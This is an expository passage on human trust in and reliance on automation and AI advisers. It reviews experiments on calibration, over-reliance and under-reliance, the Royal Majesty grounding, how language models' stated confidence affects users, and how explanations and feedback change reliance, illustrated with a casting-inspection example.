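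The result is weaker evidence that trust makes no difference. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a correlation must reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would miss a true correlation of .15 about nine times out of ten and one of .45 more than half the time. Repeating the sessions gave them more data on momentary trust, but not enough to rule out a modest effect.

### Comparing better and worse machines

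A manager deciding whether to improve a detector needs to know how inspectors will respond to the change, and comparing more trusting people with less trusting ones cannot show this. In experiments that varied the reliability of automation, Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when reliability increased.

Pharmer and colleagues explain that this comparison used effect sizes, which divide a change by the typical spread of people's scores. If habit and workload make dependence vary more than trust from person to person, the same improvement in a machine will have a smaller effect size for dependence. Behaviour also has a practical limit. An inspector who already leaves every batch to the detector can raise their rating of it from 6 to 8, but has no more batches to hand over.

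In some experiments, people rated one machine as more trustworthy without relying on it more. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of reliability on behaviour passes through trust. They estimate how much a more reliable machine raises trust and how strongly trust predicts reliance among people using equally reliable machines, then multiply the two. Suppose a more reliable detector raises inspectors' trust by 2 points, and each point of trust is associated with 4 percentage points more agreement with the detector when reliability is held constant. The effect through trust is then 8 percentage points. If agreement rises by 20 percentage points in total, the other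 12 must come about in some other way.

*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015) used this method with 44 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. The system was either 90% or 60% reliable, and its errors were either mainly false alarms or mainly misses. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It did not mediate the effect of reliability on response speed, or any effect of error type.

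The researchers measured trust halfway through the session so that the measurement would precede some of the behaviour it was supposed to explain. This makes their result better evidence of a causal link than if they had measured trust at the end. But they controlled how reliable the system was, not how much each person trusted it. A participant who noticed more errors might have given the system a lower trust rating and also disagreed with it more often, even if the lower trust didn't cause the disagreement.

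People's behaviour can also change with an aid's reliability while their stated trust stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people online whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colours split 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy for one group and worsened from 100% to 50% for the other.

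The researchers analysed results from 80 people. Those with the improving aid became somewhat more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed with theirs, and those with the worsening aid became less likely to do so. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust ratings, which participants gave every ten images, did not change significantly in either group.

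Participants may have switched more often with the better aid because they switched only when they were unsure of their own answer, not because they noticed its accuracy. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which happens more often on images they find hard to judge. When a 50% accurate aid disagrees, the person may well be right and fairly sure of it. Participants would therefore be unsure more often when the perfect aid disagreed, and would switch more often even if they thought both aids equally good. Holland and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suspect that participants had too little feedback to tell how well they were doing.

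Trust and reliance changed together in an experiment by Ebinger and colleagues. Forty drivers drove first in good weather and then in heavy rain, and could watch videos during both drives. In the rain, the car occasionally swerved slightly, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
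| Average number of times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers adjust both trust and behaviour to risk. But the experiment does not isolate risk, because the swerves were also evidence about the car's ability to steer. It also does not show that the fall in trust caused the change in behaviour. A driver who sees the car drift towards the next lane has an immediate reason to take the wheel, and might do so before forming a new opinion of the system. The reported group averages also do not show whether the drivers who lost the most trust took control most often.

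Pharmer and colleagues also infer a change in trust from a change in behaviour. In their second experiment, students followed 81% of the aid's recommendations on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. The aid was never wrong on the easy problems but was wrong 41% of the time on the hard ones. The researchers think the errors lowered trust, which then lowered compliance. They may be right, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end. They could equally have rejected particular recommendations that looked wrong without changing their opinion of the aid.

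### Sending money to strangers

Economists who study trust between people often measure behaviour with money. *How Do We Even Trust?* (Banu, 2024) reviews research that began with an investment game published by Berg and colleagues in 1995. Two anonymous strangers each receive $10. The first player can send some or all of it to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return. As in Alice and Bob's game, players who cared only about money would keep it, but over 90% of first players sent something, and many second players returned money.

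In 2000 Edward Glaeser and colleagues compared Harvard students' answers to standard survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, with their behaviour in a similar game. The answers predicted how much money students returned much better than how much they sent. Students' reports of past trusting behaviour, such as lending possessions to friends, were better at predicting how much they sent.

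Expectations could still affect reliance despite these findings. A question about "most people" doesn't specify a trustee or a task, whereas the player decides whether to send money to one particular person. Someone might think most people would cheat a stranger but a fellow student would not. Survey answers may predict who returns money because trustworthy people tend to assume others are like them.

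Trust-game research by David Dunning and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that people send money because they expect to get it back. They reported in 2014 that people trust strangers more than their tolerance for risk and their low opinion of their peers would justify. They attributed the excess to a social norm. In Banu's summary, people feel obliged to trust, and they associate distrust with guilt or anxiety.

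An expected value calculation can include guilt. Suppose a player can keep $5 or send it for a chance of getting $10 back. A player who cares only about the average amount of money should want at least a 50% chance of getting the $10 before sending the money. If the player would pay $1 to avoid feeling guilty about keeping the money, a 40% chance is enough. Banu also describes evidence of betrayal aversion, a fear of exploitation that instead makes people less willing to cooperate.

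Many behavioural economists call sending the money "trust". Banu objects that this oddly implies that people can trust someone without believing that person to be trustworthy, and suggests that some players are merely cooperating. On the definitions used in research on automation, the players are relying on a stranger whom they may trust little. The game is also an unusual test of the link between trust and reliance, because the players know almost nothing about each other. They have much less evidence on which to base an evaluation than an inspector who has worked with a colleague for years.

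### Using AI without trusting it

Pal and colleagues interviewed students who used chatbots heavily despite doubting their answers. These students also compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people with ones generated by AI. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the explanations without labels, and later with labels that were either correct or swapped. The researchers recorded the students' preferences and confidence but did not observe them using AI for their coursework.

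Part of this apparent gap between trust and reliance may be a gap between trust and use. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". A student who checks every answer uses the chatbot but relies on it much less than one who copies the answers. Students who check carefully could therefore use it heavily while trusting it little.

Surveys that ask only how often people use AI have the same limitation. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, in which about 66% of respondents said they used AI regularly and about 46% were willing to trust it. Depending on how much these two groups overlapped, between about 20% and 54% of respondents used AI regularly but were not willing to trust it.

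Those two totals don't show whether people who trust AI use it more. If 66% of the people willing to trust AI used it regularly, the same share as in the whole sample, trust and use would be unrelated. If all of them did, the relationship would be strong, but the totals would still be 66% and 46%. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each respondent's two answers, and even that could only show whether trust is linked to use, not whether it is linked to leaving AI's answers unchecked.

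### Why the relationship is often weak

Differences between people can hide how each person's reliance changes with trust. Suppose one inspector rates their trust in the detector 4 out of 10 and leaves 60% of batches to it, while a more cautious colleague rates theirs 7 but leaves only 30%. After an upgrade, their ratings rise to 6 and 9, and they leave 80% and 50% of batches to it. Both rely on the detector more as their trust rises, but the more trusting inspector relies on it less both before and after the upgrade. A researcher who only compared the two inspectors with each other would wrongly conclude that gaining trust makes an inspector rely on the detector less.

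This could explain how trust and reliance can correlate weakly across people and still change together by large amounts in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment. It cannot explain two other findings. Holland and colleagues followed the same people over 300 decisions and found that their behaviour changed while their trust did not. Ranes and colleagues measured trust after every session and still found no significant link between trust and use.

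Weak measures probably account for part of the problem. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behaviour measure)

In this formula, the reliability of a measure is the share of variation in its scores that is not random error. If the true correlation is .50, and the reliabilities are .90 for a trust questionnaire and .40 for a behaviour measure, the researcher would expect to observe a correlation of .30. The behaviour measure is often the less reliable of the two, because a few choices in a five-minute session are a poor guide to how someone usually behaves.

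Trust questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they may not all measure the same aspect of trust. People's answers to the statements in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire are very consistent with each other, but this shows only that the statements measure something in common. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* cites evidence that this questionnaire and another widely used one measure aspects of trust that are only weakly related, so they cannot both closely measure what determines reliance.

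A narrow range of trust also lowers the correlation. In many experiments, participants all use the same machine for less than an hour, so their trust in it may not vary much. If the correlation were .50 across the full range of trust, it would be only about .28 in a group with half the usual spread. Similarly, Ranes and colleagues suggest that their aviators may have considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. They might have behaved quite differently with a system that was right only 20% of the time.

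Few of these analyses include the truster's self-confidence, although people may weigh it against their trust. Suppose reliance depended entirely on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally from person to person. If they were unrelated, trust alone would correlate with reliance at .71. If self-confident people tended to trust machines more, so that the two correlated at .90, trust's correlation with reliance would fall to .22. A researcher who measured only trust would then find that it predicted little, even though it mattered just as much to each decision.

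Many participants also have nothing to lose. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments took part for course credit, and no real ship was at risk. Under definitions of trust that require vulnerability, their ratings may hardly measure trust. The students still rated the aid's ability, but a student with nothing at stake may follow the advice just to finish sooner, or ignore it out of curiosity. Higher stakes could make people act more in line with their evaluations, or make even those who trust a machine check it. Ebinger and colleagues' results do not show which effect higher stakes have, because they changed the stakes, the weather and the car's steering at the same time.

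A low correlation therefore does not show that trust has no effect on reliance. Suppose all the inspectors in a plant rate the detector between 8 and 9 and leave nearly every batch to it. The small differences in their ratings may not predict their behaviour. But if the customer returned hundreds of cracked castings and the ratings fell to 2, all the inspectors might go back to checking by hand. Still, with a correlation of .15, a trust questionnaire would be almost useless for finding out which inspectors are passing castings unchecked. The plant manager would have to count the castings each inspector examines.

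## Calibration: matching trust and reliance to what the agent can do

The plant manager can find out how much inspectors rely on the detector by counting the castings each one examines, but the count doesn't show how much they should rely on it. Suppose a batch of 1,000 castings contains 20 cracked ones. As in the earlier example, a working detector diverts 68 castings and misses one that is cracked. An inspector who examines only the diverted castings, at a minute each, finishes in just over an hour. An inspector who thinks the detector is useless examines all 1,000, which takes nearly 17 hours and finds one more cracked casting. But if the camera slips out of focus and the detector starts missing half the cracked castings, an inspector who still examines only the diverted ones will send ten cracked castings to the customer, a loss of £40,000 if each costs £4,000.

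Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which Parasuraman and Riley say can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is failing to rely on automation when one should. Lee and See add that people who misuse automation violate critical assumptions without meaning to. For example, the inspector with the blurred camera assumes that the detector still works as it did last week.

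### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003, *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*). The antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the ship's owner. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot could not detect this change and stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, which gradually pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

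The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at about 22:25 the next day, according to an earlier NTSB *Safety Recommendation* (1995). It was 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Lee and See write that it had drifted for 24 hours, but by these times the fault occurred about 33 hours before the grounding. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

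The officers had several chances to notice the error. At about 19:00 the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one at the entrance to the traffic lanes. He did not confirm this by eye because he judged from the central display that he had no need to. The buoy was probably a different one, which marked a shoal. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts then reported unexpected lights, and later blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. He could have checked the position with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that he knew was accurate in that area.

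The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The officers had mostly learned to use the equipment on the job, and apparently did not know that the receiver could switch to dead reckoning. They may have been right to think highly of satellite navigation, but they mistakenly relied on the displayed position after it had stopped coming from satellites.

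### The paper-mill operators

Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. The example comes from Shoshana Zuboff's research on workplaces that were introducing computers. She visited eight of them, including three pulp mills, according to Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988).

A low opinion of the controllers' ability may not have been the only reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of Zuboff's book, quotes people she interviewed who felt they had lost control. One compared working with the computer to "driving down the highway with your lights out" while someone else pushed the accelerator. The review does not identify their workplaces, but a mill operator who felt this way might reject a controller even while believing it was accurate. Proof of its accuracy would then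 help less than a display showing what it was doing and a way to intervene.

This case is less well documented than the shipwreck. Lee and See do not report how much the mills lost, and rejecting the controllers was disuse only if the controllers did the job better than the operators.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Besides the functional specificity described earlier, trust has temporal specificity, which is how closely it follows changes in the machine over time. The table illustrates each by comparing the share of flaws a detector finds with the share an inspector expects it to find.

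| Property | What the detector finds | Well-matched trust | Badly matched trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 80% of flaws | 80% | 95% (overtrust) or 60% (undertrust) |
| Resolution | Three models find 65%, 80% and 95% | 65%, 80% and 95% | 78%, 80% and 82% |
| Functional specificity | 95% of surface cracks, no hollow spots | 95% and 0% | 76% for both |
| Temporal specificity | 95% before lunch, 75% after it as dust collects on the lens | 95%, then 75% | 85% all day |

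An inspector's trust can be right on average and still be wrong in each case. The inspector with poor resolution correctly expects the three models to find 80% of flaws on average. But this inspector overestimates the worst model by 13 percentage points and underestimates the best by the same amount, and so has little reason to choose the best one.

The functional example works the same way. If 80 of every 100 flaws are surface cracks and 20 are hollow spots, the detector finds 76 of the 100. An inspector who expects it to find 76% of each type is right about the total, but will pass castings with hollow spots because the detector can't find them. On the *Royal Majesty*, the main problem was low temporal specificity, because the officers' trust did not fall when the receiver lost its satellite signal.

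To measure calibration, researchers need to put trust and capability on the same scale. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a game in which people sort shapes on a conveyor belt and choose what share of the work to give a robot. The robot can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. Goroza and colleagues plan to compare trust, reliance and capability as ratios.

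Equal percentages may not be best, however. The game sets the speed so that each person can sort 80% of the shapes alone. If the robot can also sort 80%, the two can sort everything as long as the robot's share is between 20% and 80%. A player who gives the robot half the work relies on it less than they could, but loses no points.

### Accurate trust with poor decisions

Suppose an aid answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its user trusts it to be right 80% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The table compares three ways of using the aid.

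| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts exactly the 80 right ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The first two users have the same calibrated trust and the same acceptance rate, but one makes 32 more correct decisions. Only that user relies on the aid appropriately, accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A user with calibrated trust correctly judges how often the aid is right overall, but to rely on it appropriately, the user also needs some way to tell which answers are wrong.

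A user with no such clue does better to accept everything than to match the acceptance rate to the aid's accuracy. If the aid is right with probability *p* and the user accepts a share *a* of its answers at random, the expected share of correct decisions is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.8, each increase of 10 percentage points in acceptance raises accuracy by 6 points. People in an experiment may therefore accept more advice and make better decisions without learning anything about spotting errors.

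Guo, Wu and colleagues separate these possibilities in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They distinguish losses caused by relying too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, a rational user would accept all 100 and make 80 correct decisions. The user who accepts 80 answers at random makes 12 fewer correct decisions because they rely too little. If the wrong answers carry a visible warning sign, a rational user would accept only the 80 right answers and make 100 correct decisions. The user who accepts 80 at random then makes 32 fewer, entirely because they ignored the signs.

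### Measures of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, people gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. Suppose an inspector judges 100 castings this way, with advice from a detector, and changes a verdict only when the detector's verdict is different.

| First verdict and advice | Castings | What the inspector does |
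|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the right verdict |
| Inspector wrong, detector right | 20 | Switches on 15 |
| Inspector right, detector wrong | 15 | Keeps the right verdict on 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the wrong verdict |

The main measures in the review use the 35 disagreements:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first verdict and right advice = 15/20 = 0.75

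relative self-reliance = right verdicts kept / cases with a right first verdict and wrong advice = 6/15 = 0.40

over-reliance = right verdicts changed to wrong ones / all disagreements = 9/35 = 0.26

under-reliance = wrong final verdicts despite right advice / all disagreements = 5/35 = 0.14

accuracy with initial disagreement = right final verdicts / all disagreements = 21/35 = 0.60

The review's printed formula for relative self-reliance has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1. The formula above instead follows the review's description in words.

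If an inspector switched at random, their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would add up to about 1, however often they switched. Here the sum is 1.15, so the inspector can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but only just well enough to improve on the detector alone. The final verdicts are right on 81 castings, compared with 75 for the inspector alone and 80 for the detector alone.

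Researchers who take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view look only at the advice and the final decision. They would count 75 cases of the inspector appropriately accepting right advice, although the inspector would have given the same verdict without it in 60 of them. Those who take the "appropriateness" view use relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which leave out cases like these 60. Researchers who take the less common "dominance" view examine whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

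All these measures need a correct answer to compare with, so they are hard to apply to an essay or a plan written by AI. Asking people to answer first may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Most people who use a chatbot at work do not write down an answer first.

### How experience revises trust

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the result of relying on someone affects the truster's view of that person's ability, benevolence and integrity, which raises or lowers trust. Suppose an inspector relies on a colleague to check castings for cracks, and a customer returns a cracked one. The inspector may conclude that the colleague cannot recognise that type of crack, which lowers perceived ability and can call for training, or that the colleague never looked, which lowers perceived integrity and can call for supervision.

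This feedback depends on the truster finding out what happened. An inspector who examines only diverted castings sees every false alarm but none of the missed cracks. In experiments with a simulated process-control system, Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation more when they trusted it more, but also monitored it less, as did the operators of Lee's pasteurisation plant. People who trust a machine too much are therefore less likely to see evidence that they should trust it less.

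When people see a fault, their trust may take several trials to adjust, as Lee found with both temporary and lasting faults. In 1992, Lee and Moray modelled these changes as a time series in which past events still affect present trust.

Some delay in adjusting trust is reasonable, because one error is weak evidence against a long record. If a detector has been right on 950 of 1,000 castings, one more error lowers its success rate from 95% to 94.9%. If it has been right on 9 of 10, one more error lowers the rate from 90% to 82%. But if the error is the first sign of a broken camera, the 1,000 earlier results are no longer a guide to how well the detector works, and the inspector should stop relying on it until someone has checked it.

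Knowing how a machine works helps people tell a chance error from a fault. Lee and See say people base their trust in automation on three types of information: its performance (what it does), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They suggest that trust is sturdier when it has several of these bases than when it has only one. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* could see the position on the display, but they lacked process information because they didn't know the receiver had a mode in which it stopped using satellites.

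Trust may also be slow to recover when a machine improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people identified the dominant colour in images with the help of an automated aid over 300 trials. When the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and then fell. Trust also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but it rose in a second experiment where reliability increased from 70% to 100%.

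Part of the fall in trust in the group that started at 50% may have been justified. With two colours to choose from, a 50% reliable aid is no better than a coin toss, and people who expected more had reason to trust it less. But the aid was perfect by the end of the session. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after an unreliable start, and recommend that people begin using automation only once it is reliable enough. Holland and colleagues changed reliability in the same way and found no significant change in trust, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

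People also differ in how closely their trust follows a machine's performance, and trusting people are not necessarily worse at this. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Making people generally more suspicious of machines may therefore not help them notice errors.

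### Stating how sure the system is

If a system indicated which of its answers were doubtful, users could check those and accept the rest. Large language models have some of the information needed to do this, because the probabilities they assign to possible answers partly predict whether the answer they give is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches users.

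The 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, they then gave their own answer. Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare people's confidence with the model's. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 50 answers, 35 of which are right, and 60% sure of each of another 50, 30 of which are right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

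| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the model's explanations (their AUC was low). They also overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the questions right, so people who expected the models' usual performance would have been too confident. This does not explain the low AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers. The models are now old, so the gaps may be a different size with current ones.

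In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Both these phrases and the length of the explanation strongly affected people's confidence. People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's beliefs were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate.

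The wording therefore improved trust without improving decisions. Most participants lacked expert knowledge, and knowing that one of four answers is probably wrong does not reveal which of the others is right. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful might be more useful to someone who can look up the facts or ask an expert. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the study does not show how people would act once they learned they could rely on its warnings.

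Stated uncertainty can also change reliance without improving accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence score was high. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases with low scores were hard for them too. In other research the paper summarises, hedged language made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

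Even detailed warnings can have unwanted effects. The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations an answer asserts, and for the whole answer. Marking tokens increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect its errors. Marking relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own warnings instead of checking elsewhere. Marking relations or whole answers also made people less confident in their final answers.

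Relying on a model's warnings is risky if they are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. A user who accepted only confident-sounding answers from such a model would be choosing the ones less likely to be correct.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation might help people catch a mistake by exposing bad reasoning, or it might just make the advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in an experiment with 240 people, 60 in each condition. Participants judged whether the asking price of each of 16 used cars was reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and a recommendation from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a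 written explanation, and some saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

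Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which was significant in the planned one-sided test. They made people more likely to accept right advice but not measurably better at rejecting wrong advice. The separate assessments had a smaller, non-significant effect on overall accuracy, but clearly made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. The increase came when the photo-based and technical assessments agreed. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not.

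Nearly all the improvement from the first condition to the last came from accepting more advice. People followed the AI in 64.9% of cases in the first condition and 74.1% in the last. The AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting another 9.2% of its recommendations at random would raise accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points, and accuracy actually rose by 5.1. If the AI had been right less than half the time, the same increase in acceptance would have made decisions worse.

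In every condition, participants would have done better by accepting all the advice and getting 75% of their decisions right. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Participants received a fixed payment and weren't buying a car, so they had little reason to study the explanations closely.

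An earlier experiment found a similar shift with explanations that used examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people corrected more of their own mistakes with examples than with explanations based on the features of a case (relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher). But they also gave up more of their own right answers with examples than with no explanation (relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower).

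Showing people the evidence might work better than explaining the conclusion, because they can check the evidence themselves. But according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments on sources had mixed results. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust in an answer even when they give it little support. Similarly, showing an inspector the part of the image that the detector classified as a crack would help only if the inspector examined it.

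Self-reported reliance is not enough to evaluate designs meant to calibrate reliance on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it correlated at .425 with following the AI's advice, but people who report high reliance and follow bad advice also raise that correlation.

### Giving feedback and asking people to think first

Feedback about results gives people evidence that a system's own statements cannot. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. Feedback can therefore change reliance, but it does not necessarily help people recognise individual errors. Learning that a detector is right about 80% of castings does not show which ones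 it misjudged. Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of a system among the influences that made reliance less appropriate, so showing people a system's failures could lead them to rely on it too little.

Feedback is more useful when it shows where the errors occur. An inspector could put ten castings with known surface cracks through the line each morning. A working detector, which catches 95% of cracks, would miss two or more of them on about 9% of mornings, compared with about 99% for a detector that had started missing half. If the inspector also included ten castings with known hollow spots, the test would show that the detector can't find those. The inspector could then rely on it for surface cracks and use X-rays for hollow spots.

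Cognitive forcing methods prompt people to think first and are meant to stop them from accepting advice automatically. For example, a system can withhold the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that made reliance more appropriate, but give no effect sizes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that it may reduce over-reliance only by requiring more effort. People may not think this effort is worthwhile. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people over-relied less when a correct answer mattered more, as with an email to a boss compared with judging the tone of a tweet.

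Making people more critical can also lead them to reject good advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that acted as an analyser and one that acted as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The analyser reduced both, but only when the AI performed badly.

Whether a devil's advocate is worth using therefore depends on whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more harm. The factory could accept more under-reliance, because a missed crack costs £4,000 and an unnecessary examination takes a minute. A hospital with too few doctors might lose more from the time they spend rechecking good advice than it gains from the errors they catch.
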